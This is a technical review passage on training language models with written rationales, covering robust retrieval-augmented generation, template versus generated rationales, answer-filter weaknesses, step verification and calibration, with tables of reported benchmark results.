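Later evidence suggests that some methods of training models to handle noisy documents lose their value as models improve. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing the documents that accompany each training question, along with methods that change the training objective. One of the latter, IRM, penalizes a model when its performance varies between retrieval conditions. Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) trained with IRM gave exactly the expected answer 46.7% of the time on average over four question sets, compared with 41.1% when trained with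 documents picked at random from the search results. With Llama 3 (eight billion parameters), training with random documents scored 48.3%, higher than IRM at 46.9% and slightly higher than RetRobust's mixture at 47.8%.

This fits RetRobust's poor results in the InstructRAG experiments, which used the same Llama 3 model. But Ding and colleagues compared only methods that train the model to give the answer alone, so their results don't show whether rationales lose their value in the same way. Simple training still greatly improved on the untrained Llama 3, which averaged 34.8% in their tests.

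### Harder documents and stricter selection

InstructRAG uses whatever noise the search engine returns, while later work often creates noise deliberately. In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite a passage that contains the answer, changing the names, places or dates that matter. The model also rewords the question more loosely, so that both passages seem to answer it. In the lighthouse example, this would turn Document 1 into something like Document 2. Another prompt scores each altered passage from 1 to 5 for how effective a distractor it is, and the method tries up to five times to reach a score of 4.

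PrismRAG also trains on reasoning, but selects it more strictly than InstructRAG. The generator first writes a strategy for each question, then follows it to an answer. A model grades the reasoning and the answer separately on a four-point scale, and an example enters the training set only if its reasoning gets the top grade and its answer is correct. After six failed attempts, the generator revises its earlier reasoning in response to the criticism, for up to four more tries. The final set has 10,342 examples, about a quarter of them built around altered passages.

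The learner was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Kachuee and colleagues used a factuality score, the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of false ones, so a refusal lowers the score less than an error. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, PrismRAG scored 83.8 and the model without fine-tuning scored 78.4. Fine-tuning on bare answers lowered the score to 73.1. A version of STaR adapted to retrieved documents, with one fixed set of reasoning instructions, lowered it to 72.9, so written reasoning was evidently not enough by itself to improve the score. On CRAG, the largest of the benchmarks, PrismRAG raised the score from 34.2 to 39.2. Both parts of the method contributed, since the score was only 37.0 without the altered passages and 36.1 without the strategies.

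The other 11 benchmarks had only 100 questions each, and the gains were uneven. PrismRAG lost 12 points on FinQA, which requires calculations with financial data, and 4 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts.

Like PrismRAG, *RAGShaper* (2026) builds training examples with planted distractors, but for agents that run their own searches. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, generates the examples. It is much larger than the two Qwen3 models trained on them, which have 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

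### Rewarding the sorting itself

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy a rationale even if it isn't the best way to reach the answer. *ClueAnchor* (2025) instead samples several responses, each with its own reasoning, and trains the model towards the one that earns the highest reward. Some researchers have gone further and used full reinforcement learning, where they have tried rewarding the model for sorting documents as well as for its final answer.

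*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a small experiment on whether reasoning first improves evidence extraction. DeepSeek-R1 read the retrieved passages for 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, reasoned about them, extracted the evidence and gave an answer. About 620 cases remained after an answer filter. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one on the reasoning followed by the evidence and one on the evidence alone, and tested both on questions whose passages contained the answer. The first copy's extracted evidence included the answer 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the second. On HotpotQA, which neither copy had trained on, the figures were 67.7% and 60.6%.

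Their full method, EviOmni, drops the written examples and uses GRPO. The model reasons and extracts evidence, then produces three answers: one from the passages and the reasoning, one from the extracted evidence alone, and one from the passages, reasoning and evidence together. Each answer's reward depends on how many words it shares with the reference answer. The answer from the evidence alone is the important test, because the model can't make up for a missing clue by looking back at the passages. Other rewards encourage short evidence and the right format. People still have to supply the reference answers.

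EviOmni's main benefit is shorter evidence. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, its evidence was 38 times shorter than the original passages, and 41.1% of the answers matched exactly, compared with 42.0% with the full passages. On HotpotQA, it did slightly better than the full passages, 20.5% to 19.2%. EviOmni also scored higher with eight irrelevant passages added to each question than FilCo, an earlier method that extracts evidence without reasoning first, scored with none added.

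Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, divide the task into three skills and train one at a time: deciding whether to search, judging the documents, and answering. For the decision to search, the reward depends on whether the model could have answered unaided. If it could not, searching earns 1 and not searching costs 1. If it could, an unnecessary search costs 0.5 and doing without earns 0.5. For each document, the model has to choose among three labels: golden, inconsequential and irrelevant. Its reward is

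$$r(d)=\tanh\big(\beta\,[\,p(c^*)-\max_{c\neq c^*}p(c)\,]\big)$$

where c\* is the correct label, p(c) is the probability the model gives to label c, and β controls how sharply the reward changes. A confident correct judgment therefore earns more than a hesitant one. A scheduler gives more training time to whichever skill is currently changing fastest. The scheme needs a correct label for every document, while InstructRAG needs only a reference answer for every question.

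With Qwen3-1.7B, ARMOR averaged 63.9% over three sets of multi-step questions, with GPT-5 judging the answers. The same model averaged 38.9% with ordinary retrieval and 46.0% with IRCoT, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with searching. Much of ARMOR's advantage came from sets it had trained on. It beat IRCoT by 28.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but by only 2.3 on HotpotQA, which it had not trained on. With Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters), the gap on HotpotQA was 6.8 points.

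Chain-of-Note, in which the model writes a note on each document before it answers, was the baseline most like a denoising rationale. It raised the Qwen model's average from 38.9% to 49.2% but lowered the Llama model's from 41.9% to 37.8%, so commenting on each document doesn't reliably help small models. InstructRAG is not among the baselines of PrismRAG, EviOmni or ARMOR, although Wang and colleagues describe it as earlier work. The published figures can't be compared because the learners, test questions and scoring differ.

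Other researchers change how the documents reach the model. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) places the passages inside a reasoning model's chain of thought. This helped most when the passages were deliberately misleading. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) keeps unhelpful evidence and labels it as such while the system continues to search. The system's scores fell only slightly when about 70% of the documents were irrelevant, but the irrelevant documents were chosen at random, which makes them easier to reject than a near match like the Kestrel Island lighthouse.

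### Why filtering is hard

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, attribute the difficulty of filtering out irrelevant text to attention, which a language model uses to carry information from one token to another. Attention compares tokens in pairs, but relevance often depends on three or more. If a document says that Bob is exhausted and the question is how Bob feels, "exhausted" is relevant only because it describes Bob and the question asks about his feelings. A model needs several layers of attention to combine these pieces, which is hard for the small models that usually do the searching.

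Large models have enough layers, but Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to teach them. Let x_i and x_j be the vectors that represent two tokens. Before training, token i gives token j the attention score x_iᵀWx_j, and fine-tuning adds x_iᵀΔWx_j. The model turns scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. To remove noise, the added amount must be strongly negative for irrelevant tokens. To leave the model's reasoning undisturbed, it must be almost the same for all relevant ones, because a difference of 1 between two of them changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of about 2.7. If the new weights are to stay within a fraction ε of the ideal ones, the added amounts for relevant tokens can differ by no more than roughly

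$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

which is about 0.105 for a tolerance of 10%. A single matrix ΔW can rarely meet both demands. The analysis covers one attention head, and a model has many, so one could filter while another reasons. The researchers reply that fine-tuning changes an existing model too little to bring about such a division of labour.

Their remedy passes the added amount through a curve that rises steeply around zero and then flattens, so irrelevant tokens fall well below relevant ones, while the relevant ones stay close together. This raised the average score of Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) from 72.0% with standard fine-tuning to 74.2% across five question sets, each with three distracting documents mixed in with the useful ones.

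Putting the question before the documents was a simpler change that also helped, raising the untrained Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.7% to 52.4%. A language model reads from left to right, so when the documents come first, it processes them without access to the question. InstructRAG's fine-tuned learner reads the documents first. Liu and colleagues did not test rationales, but their account suggests one way a denoising rationale could help. A model that answers at once has only the question's few tokens in which to work out which documents matter. A rationale adds perhaps a hundred more, all generated with access to both the question and the documents.

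## A template, a small generator and a large one compared

Wei and colleagues compared three sources of rationales for InstructRAG and kept the rest of the method the same. In one version, a simple rule fills in a template. In the other two, Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters write the rationales. If a rationale helped only by putting more text before the answer, the template might do as well as a paragraph from a model.

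The rule searches the retrieved documents for the reference answer as a string. If it finds a match, the rationale includes "only documents {documents} contain relevant information to answer the question", with the numbers of the matching documents filled in. If not, it includes "none of them contain relevant information to answer the question". Either way, the rationale ends with "Based on my knowledge and the provided contents, the answer is: {answer}." In the lighthouse example, only Document 1 contains "1874", so the filled-in template has the right document and the right year, but it has no slot for explaining why Document 2 is misleading.

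The table gives scores in percent. "Prompted" means that two examples went into the prompt and the weights stayed fixed.

| Source of the rationales | PopQA, fine-tuned | ASQA, fine-tuned | PopQA, prompted | ASQA, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare answers) | 61.0 | 43.8 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Template | 59.6 | 46.3 | 60.0 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 47.6 | 64.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 49.1 | 64.8 | 47.9 |

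The learner was almost certainly the 8B model throughout. Wei and colleagues don't state this outright for the last row, but the 8B model is their default learner and they present the comparison as one of generator size. The prompted scores in that row also differ from the 70B learner's prompted scores in their main results (65.5% on PopQA and 47.8% on ASQA).

Template rationales did worse than bare answers in three of the four settings. On PopQA they also did worse than giving the untrained model the documents without examples, which scored 62.3%.

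### How much could be chance

A score p on n test questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

PopQA has 1,399 test questions, so the standard error of a score is about 1.3 points. ASQA has 948, so the standard error is at most 1.6 points. It may be smaller because ASQA answers can earn partial credit, which varies less than all-or-nothing marks. If the two scores being compared are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.8 points on PopQA and at most 2.3 on ASQA.

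On PopQA, the template does clearly worse than the 8B generator's rationales, by 6.6 points (3.6 standard errors) after fine-tuning and 4.2 points (2.3 standard errors) with prompting. On ASQA, it is 1.3 points worse after fine-tuning and 3.3 with prompting, which chance could explain. The template may also be worse than bare answers with no rationale, but its largest deficit there, 3.1 points on PopQA with prompting, is only 1.7 standard errors.

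Moving from the 8B to the 70B generator added 0.8 and 1.5 points after fine-tuning and 0.6 and 3.2 points with prompting. The first three gains are each smaller than one standard error, and the fourth is about 1.4 standard errors. The PopQA gains, 0.8 and 0.6 points, amount to roughly 11 and 8 questions. All four comparisons favour the larger generator, which would happen one time in sixteen if the generator made no difference and the comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because fine-tuning and prompting use the same rationales and test questions.

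Paired data would settle much of this. Both learners answered the same questions, so what matters is the number of questions d that exactly one of them got right. The standard error of the difference is then roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

If the learners differed on 70 PopQA questions, 5% of the total, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the 0.8-point gain would still be unconvincing. The gain would reach two standard errors only if they differed on about 30 questions or fewer. The 3.2-point gain on ASQA would pass the same test if the learners differed on up to a quarter of the questions, counting each answer as simply right or wrong. The total scores don't show how many questions the learners differed on. The calculation also leaves out chance variation from the training run and from the choice of the two examples in the prompt.

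Wei and colleagues conclude from these figures that "self-synthesized" rationales provide better supervision when stronger models generate them. But training an 8B learner on rationales written by a 70B model is distillation from a model nearly nine times as large, not training on self-generated rationales.

### Why string matching picks the wrong documents

Wei and colleagues blame the template's poor results on its matching rule, which matches characters and ignores the document's meaning. One of their examples shows how this can happen. The question is where Catherine Tishem was born, and the reference answer is Norwich, England. According to a rationale written by a model, one document reports that she was from Breda and moved to an exile community in Norwich, and another describes her as a woman from Antwerp. A search for "Norwich" picks the first document, so the template would present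 it as evidence of her birthplace, although it mentions Norwich only as somewhere she went later.

The model's rationale was also flawed. It inferred from the documents that she was born in Antwerp, then answered Norwich. But the contradiction was explicit, and a language model acting as judge pointed it out. The template would have named a document and an answer, with no reasoning to connect them that a judge could check.

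String matching can also miss good evidence. If Document 1 in the lighthouse example had dated the start of building to 1871 and the first lighting to "three years later", it would support the answer 1874 without containing that string. The template's rationale would then be that no document was relevant.

Bad matches can't be the whole explanation, though. In another test, the 8B generator wrote rationales that explained each answer from its own knowledge, without seeing the documents. These rationales can't distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones, yet fine-tuning on them gave 64.5% on PopQA, 4.9 points above the template, and 45.2% on ASQA, slightly below it. String-match scoring may account for some of the template's deficit, since a paragraph of reasoning has more room to mention a reference answer in passing than a template with a single slot. Wei and colleagues report no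 GPT-4o scores for the template.

### When the procedure is known exactly

Templates do much better when the rule can carry out the reasoning itself. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write the steps of an algorithm in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. In their format, the working for 38 + 45 is:

```
3 8 + 4 5 , C: 0
3 + 4 , 3 C: 1
, 8 3 C: 0
0 8 3
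```

C is the carry digit. The second line shows 8 + 5 = 13, with 3 written down and 1 carried. The third adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8. A short program can write any number of these, and every step is correct.

Nye and colleagues made 100,000 such examples with numbers of up to eight digits and used them to train models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters. Above a certain size, these models learned to add, while models trained on sums without working did not, even at the largest size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training, the models trained without working failed completely, while larger models trained with it did better than smaller ones. The method also helped with polynomials, where the working evaluates each term and then adds the results. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 50.7% of 2,000 test problems after training with the working and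 31.8% after training without it, a difference far larger than sampling error would explain.

Someone still has to design the steps for each task, which Nye and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. For computer programs, they avoided this by having Python produce the working, listing each line as it runs and the value of every variable afterwards. A 137-billion-parameter model trained on these traces correctly predicted the output of 41.5% of simple synthetic programs, compared with 20% for one trained on outputs alone. On human-written programs, with only 374 training tasks, the model trained on traces did worse, scoring 5% against 10%. Performance improved when the researchers added traces from more programs, including some that the model had written.

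Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) showed in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* that training on perfectly accurate working can make a capable model perform worse. They collected about 15,000 examples by running Python programs under a debugger. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score on seven tests of mathematics, coding, science and reasoning after training on different versions of these examples.

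| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| The debugger's raw log | 36.4 |
| Reasoning by Qwen3-32B without the log | 56.9 |
| The log, reworded by Qwen3-32B | 58.5 |

Training on the raw logs lowered some scores far more than others. Accuracy on the mathematics part of LiveBench, a broad benchmark, fell from 59.5% to 3.1%, but on MATH500, a set of competition problems, it fell only from 86.4% to 84.8%. The learner had evidently kept its mathematical ability. Jung and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between a debugger's log and reasoning in ordinary language.

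Having the model reword the facts in the program's log removed the damage and kept most of the accuracy. In a sample of 200 rationales, OpenAI's o3 model judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of the reworded ones and 73.0% of those written without a log. Training on the reworded rationales still improved on no training by less than two points.

### Cost, coverage and ease of audit

Once someone has written the rule, a template can produce rationales for a hundred thousand questions with almost no compute. A generator has to run at least once for every question, and InstructRAG's training sets range from 4,353 questions for ASQA to 167,454 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. But adapting a generator to a new task takes very little design work. Wei and colleagues used one prompt for all five datasets and changed only a short instruction at the end. Nye and colleagues needed a new format for each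 kind of problem until they turned to running code, which works only for problems that a program can solve.

Templates are easier to audit, provided the rule is sound. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) uses CoTemp QA, a dataset whose questions come with a list of dated facts, such as where someone worked and when. A question might ask which other employer the person had during the same period. The rule-built rationale states how the two periods relate, then copies the fact that answers the question. The dataset records both, so a program can check each step, which would be impossible for most free text.

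Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared these rule-built rationales with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning that had passed an answer filter, and with GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of that reasoning. They fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion parameters. R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four. The rule-built rationales did worse than all three kinds of model-written text.

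People preferred the rule-built rationales to R1's reasoning, the reverse of the earlier ranking. A hundred participants, 25 for each kind of rationale, rated them on a five-point scale. The rule-built rationales scored 4.84 for how well people could follow each step without confusion, and R1's reasoning scored 3.46. For mental demand, where lower is better, the scores were 2.31 and 4.65.

A readable rationale may still have little to do with how the learner reached its answer. Bhambri and colleagues also trained learners on rationales that deliberately gave the wrong relation and the wrong fact but ended with the correct answer, and this did not consistently lower accuracy. One question was about a man's other employer in 1965 and 1966. A one-billion-parameter Llama trained this way cited a job he held in February 1959 as the relevant fact, then named the correct employer, a museum where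 he worked from 1964 to 1975. An auditor could easily spot the false step, but correcting it would not explain how the model reached the right answer.

### Rationales written by people

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared human rationales on CommonsenseQA with ones generated by T5-base, a small model even then. The learner, also T5-base, read the rationale as part of its input in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model gains by learning to write rationales. The learner scored 57.0% without rationales, 96.6% with human rationales from ECQA, a carefully edited collection, and only 44.6% with generated ones.

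Much of the advantage of human rationales came from revealing the answer. Raters judged that 83% of the ECQA rationales they saw revealed the correct option. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for rationales that add background knowledge without revealing the answer, but found only 59 among the 1,221 in the development set of CoS-E, the older collection that STaR's crowdworkers had ranked low. On those 59 questions, with the human rationale included in the input, a learner trained with a small share of such rationales scored 59.9%, compared with 40.7% for one trained without any. Part of that gap may reflect practice in reading rationales more than the knowledge in them. Across the whole development set, adding the CoS-E rationales to the input lowered the score of the learner trained without rationales from 57.0% to 46.1%. Most CoS-E rationales were worthless as explanations. For example,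 the entire rationale for a question about why someone would like a large house is "This word is most relevant".

Even in ECQA, the better collection, the writers always explained the correct option first and the wrong ones afterwards, unintentionally producing something close to a template. After training with 5% of these rationales in their original order, the learner scored 93.9% on test questions whose rationales kept that order and 76.7% when the researchers shuffled the sentences. It had partly learned to choose whichever option the rationale explained first.

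The result reverses with stronger generators. Chandra and colleagues found that a small model learned more from generated solutions to MATH problems than from human ones. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) found the same for harder problems and a much larger model. They asked former competition solvers to write detailed solutions to 50 problems, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on those solutions. They tested it on 256 problems from recent American competitions, with 64 attempts at each.

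| Training solutions to the 50 problems | Number of solutions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 50 | 5.5 |
| Human, fourth version | 50 | 4.5 |
| Human, fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 7.8 to 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,499 to 4,953 | 11.5 to 12.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 19.3 |

The volunteers tried two ways to make their solutions more useful, but neither helped. In the second version they marked obstacles and fresh attempts with phrases such as "But wait...", and in the third they worked through easy special cases first. Du and colleagues suspect that it matters whether a solution presents its steps in the order they were discovered. People usually write a solution after they have found it and tend to put the conclusion before the steps that support it, while a reasoning model such as QwQ writes each step as it reaches it.

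The two generators in the table have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain why QwQ's solutions worked better, but QwQ had been trained to reason at length. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct add self-checks and false starts to its own solutions, the learner did no better, which suggests that the signs of exploration aren't enough. These results rest on only fifty problems, and the researchers still think well-chosen human reasoning could work.

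### Where rationales help and where they hurt

Some tasks may not need rationales. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) on 18 datasets, once with bare answers and once with rationales from GPT-3.5. They built a training set of 20,000 examples for each dataset and kept only rationales that led to the reference answer. Training on rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems and also helped on two sets of science questions. Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, including some that involve judging whether two questions mean the same thing or working out whom a sentence refers to.

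Some of the losses were tiny, and some depended on the training settings. On QQP, a set of paired questions from Quora, rationales lowered the score by 9.2 points at first but by only 4.7 after the researchers searched for better settings. The gain of 50.9 points on GSM8K did not change.

To find out what caused the harm, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales on three datasets with meaningless placeholder tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of training on bare answers, so the harm must have come from the rationales' content rather than the extra length or the delay before the answer. This fits the template's failure on PopQA, where some of the content was probably false, but Wei and colleagues did not test that explanation by replacing the template's text with placeholders.

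Zhu and colleagues also read 100 outputs in which the learner trained on rationales was wrong and the one trained on answers was right. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, and in 18 it missed the point. For example, given a report that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a conference, the learner reasoned about corporate decisions and classified the story as business, but the reference answer was science and technology. Another 23 only restated the question, and in two the answer contradicted the reasoning.

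Rationales helped more on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues measured difficulty by the learner's accuracy after training on answers alone, and fitted a straight line relating it to the gain from rationales. If the line slopes downward, as in their plot, it crosses zero at about 84% accuracy, above which rationales would be expected to hurt. The fit overstates how predictable the gain is, because the gain is the new score minus the old one, so a high old score automatically lowers it. The length of the rationales that the untrained Llama 2 writes for a task avoids this flaw, and it correlated less strongly with the gain (0.71 rather than 0.93). The length of GPT-3.5's rationales did not correlate with the gain.

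Training on rationales also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. The researchers sampled ten answers to every question, took the share that agreed as the model's confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the five datasets where this gap shrank most, four of them mathematical, it was 51 points after training on bare answers and 6 after training on rationales. When faced with arithmetic problems it can't solve, a model trained on bare answers tends to repeat the same wrong answer, while one that writes out its reasoning gives different answers more often, which is a useful sign that it may be wrong.

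Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on six datasets with rationales from two stronger generators, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, and training on the rationales still lowered accuracy on some of the tasks.

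## What passes when only the answer is checked

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the rationales that lowered accuracy had all passed an answer filter, which accepts any argument that reaches the correct answer, whether or not the argument is sound. Zelikman and colleagues collected bad arguments that would pass such a filter in an appendix to *STaR*.

Some rationales that reach the correct answer only restate the question. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that the answer must be something a person would get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer was therefore "increased knowledge". Other rationales assume the answer before giving any reason for it. Asked what small mishap a singer has when he catches his foot on a wire, the model began by saying that the answer must be something that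 would cause the singer to stumble, when "stumble" was itself the answer. Others offer a true but useless fact. To explain why a small dog was barking up a tree after a squirrel ran home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs.

### How often a guess gets through

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes the filter 20% of the time. Simple shortcuts, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, raise this to about 30%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. The share of accepted rationales that rest on a guess is then

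$$\frac{(1-k)\,g}{k+(1-k)\,g}$$

The denominator is the model's accuracy, which for GPT-J was 36.6% before training. If g = 0.2, GPT-J answered about 21% of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses made up 43% of the rationales that passed. If g = 0.3, guesses made up 74%. The share falls as accuracy rises, to only 11% at 68.8% accuracy and g = 0.2. On yes-or-no questions, where g = 0.5, if a model could answer 21% without guessing, about two thirds of its training set would be guesses.

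Sampling more attempts per question makes it more likely that a lucky guess passes. If the model guesses at random and independently each time, the chance that at least one of ten guesses passes is 89% with five options (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and 99.9% with two. Real attempts tend to repeat one another, which lowers these figures.

Flawed reasoning can pass an answer check even on open-ended mathematics problems, where a blind guess rarely succeeds. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions into types. In one, a mistake doesn't affect the result. For example, the model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. In another, the model divides by x without checking that x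 isn't zero, and the answer happens to be correct anyway. In a "miracle step", the right expression suddenly appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

One remedy is to score the steps with a second model. *Beyond Correctness* ranks correct-answer solutions by these scores and discards the lower half. This removed 66% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random.

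### Testing a rationale on follow-up questions

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, test whether a rationale also helps with related questions. Their method, CREST, samples 16 rationales per question. It then puts each rationale back into the prompt and asks the model separately whether each option is correct. The grape question would produce five follow-ups, one for each option, such as "mouth" or "grocery cart". With F options, CREST keeps a rationale if it leads to the reference answer and to at least F − t correct replies to the follow-ups, where t is the number of mistakes allowed.

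The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in percent. ReClor contains logic questions from graduate entrance exams, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

| Training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales, answer filter only | 64.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| Rationales, answer and follow-up filters | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Full CREST | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Bare answers | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 |

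The follow-up filter added 0.7 to 1.7 points. On CommonsenseQA, the gain was ten questions out of 1,221. Full CREST adds preference learning, which trains the model on pairs of rationales to favour the one that did better on the original question or the follow-ups. Preference learning helped more than the filter did on ReClor and CommonsenseQA. But training on answers alone was still far better on ReClor, and with Gemma 7B it was better on all three datasets.

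The test is also fairly lenient. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was highest with two mistakes allowed, yet a model that answered "no" to all five follow-up questions would make only one. A circular rationale could also pass, since naming the right option is enough to answer every follow-up.

### Recomputing the steps

In arithmetic, a program can check the steps directly. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, accepts a solution to a GSM8K word problem only if it passes four checks:

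1. The final answer matches the reference answer.
2. At least 80% of the calculations that the program can find in the text are correct.
3. No named quantity changes by more than half between two mentions that are more than two steps apart.
4. The quantities make sense, so there are no negative or fractional numbers of people.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking generated eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems. The answer filter alone would have kept 46,836 solutions. The four checks kept 30,983, rejecting 34% of the solutions with correct answers. A typical rejected solution contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45.

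Zhang then ran five rounds of training under each rule. The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500, which it did not train on.

| Rule for keeping solutions | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution per problem | 82.1 | 73.2 | 41.4 |
| Answer filter | 84.8 | 85.8 | 46.2 |
| All four checks | 84.2 | 91.0 | 51.2 |

The stricter rule was no better than the answer filter after one round but did better in later rounds, which fits Zhang's explanation that errors compound as the model trains on its own output. Each round here continued from the previous round's model. STaR goes back to the original model every time, so errors may compound less there.

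The checker has large gaps. If it finds no calculation in a solution, the solution passes the second check automatically, as about a fifth of the solutions with correct answers did in the first round. A solution can also pass with one wrong calculation in five. The program can confirm that 9 × 5 = 45, but not that the problem called for multiplying 9 by 5. The results come from one small model and one kind of problem.

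Where no program can check the steps, researchers can train a classifier to judge them, but it learns only what its labels record. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a "reasoning-correctness classifier" on 200 questions. They labelled a rationale "true" whenever its answer matched the reference answer, so lucky guesses counted as correct reasoning and the classifier had no examples of a right answer labelled "false" for bad reasoning. It was still useful for choosing training data. Training on 2,911 rationales that it selected from answers to 100,000 unlabelled questions raised a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of word problems from 25.2% to 30.1%.

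### Wrong steps and scrambled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how much wrong steps matter to the learner by deliberately damaging rationales. They took 4,618 long solutions to hard mathematics problems, written by QwQ-32B-Preview and all ending in the correct answer, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of this set. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions.

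| Training rationales | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7 |
| Original, all with correct answers | 66.3 |
| Same number, all with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

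Li and colleagues found that false content in the training texts did little harm until every digit was random, but shuffling true steps eliminated the whole gain from training. They shuffled only the exploratory reasoning and left the final solution in each text intact, so a clean solution was not enough to teach the skill. The model trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

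The small differences in the table are unreliable. The four test sets count equally in the average, and one of them, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 questions, so a single AIME question moves the average by 0.8 points. Three AIME questions account for most of the 3.2-point drop from training on wrong answers. The drop from shuffling is more reliable because accuracy fell on all four sets, including by 7.4 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

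These results come from one large learner that already solved 84.8% of MATH500. It knew much of the mathematics and mainly had to learn to reason at length, check its work and abandon approaches that fail. A model can still learn this from solutions with wrong digits, and solutions with wrong answers also tend to contain many correct steps. But when Chandra and colleagues trained a much smaller model on solutions full of invented formulas, it got worse. The experiment with the large learner also doesn't cover rationales that have to supply facts, such as a medical explanation or a verdict on a retrieved document. And it measured only final answers, so a learner could score well while writing false steps.

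Li and colleagues trained their model once. In Zhang's experiment, bad arithmetic was also harmless after one round but harmful after five. Correct steps may therefore matter more when a model repeatedly trains on its own output.

### Confidence after repeated training

An answer filter discards every failed attempt, so the learner never trains on an example of its own reasoning going wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that this makes models overconfident. After each answer, they ask the model whether the answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then sort the N answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

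$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and acc_m and conf_m are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The first bin is off by 0.15 and the second by nothing, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

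The experiments support the argument only in part. On MATH, STaR training raised the calibration error in three of six models, but the rise was large only in Qwen3-4B, from 0.093 to 0.273. On GSM8K, the same model's error fell from 0.364 to 0.099. The measure also doesn't separate overconfidence from underconfidence. After STaR training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 78.5% of GSM8K questions correctly but had a calibration error of 0.541. Overconfidence can contribute no more than the share of wrong answers, 0.215, so most of that error came from underconfidence.

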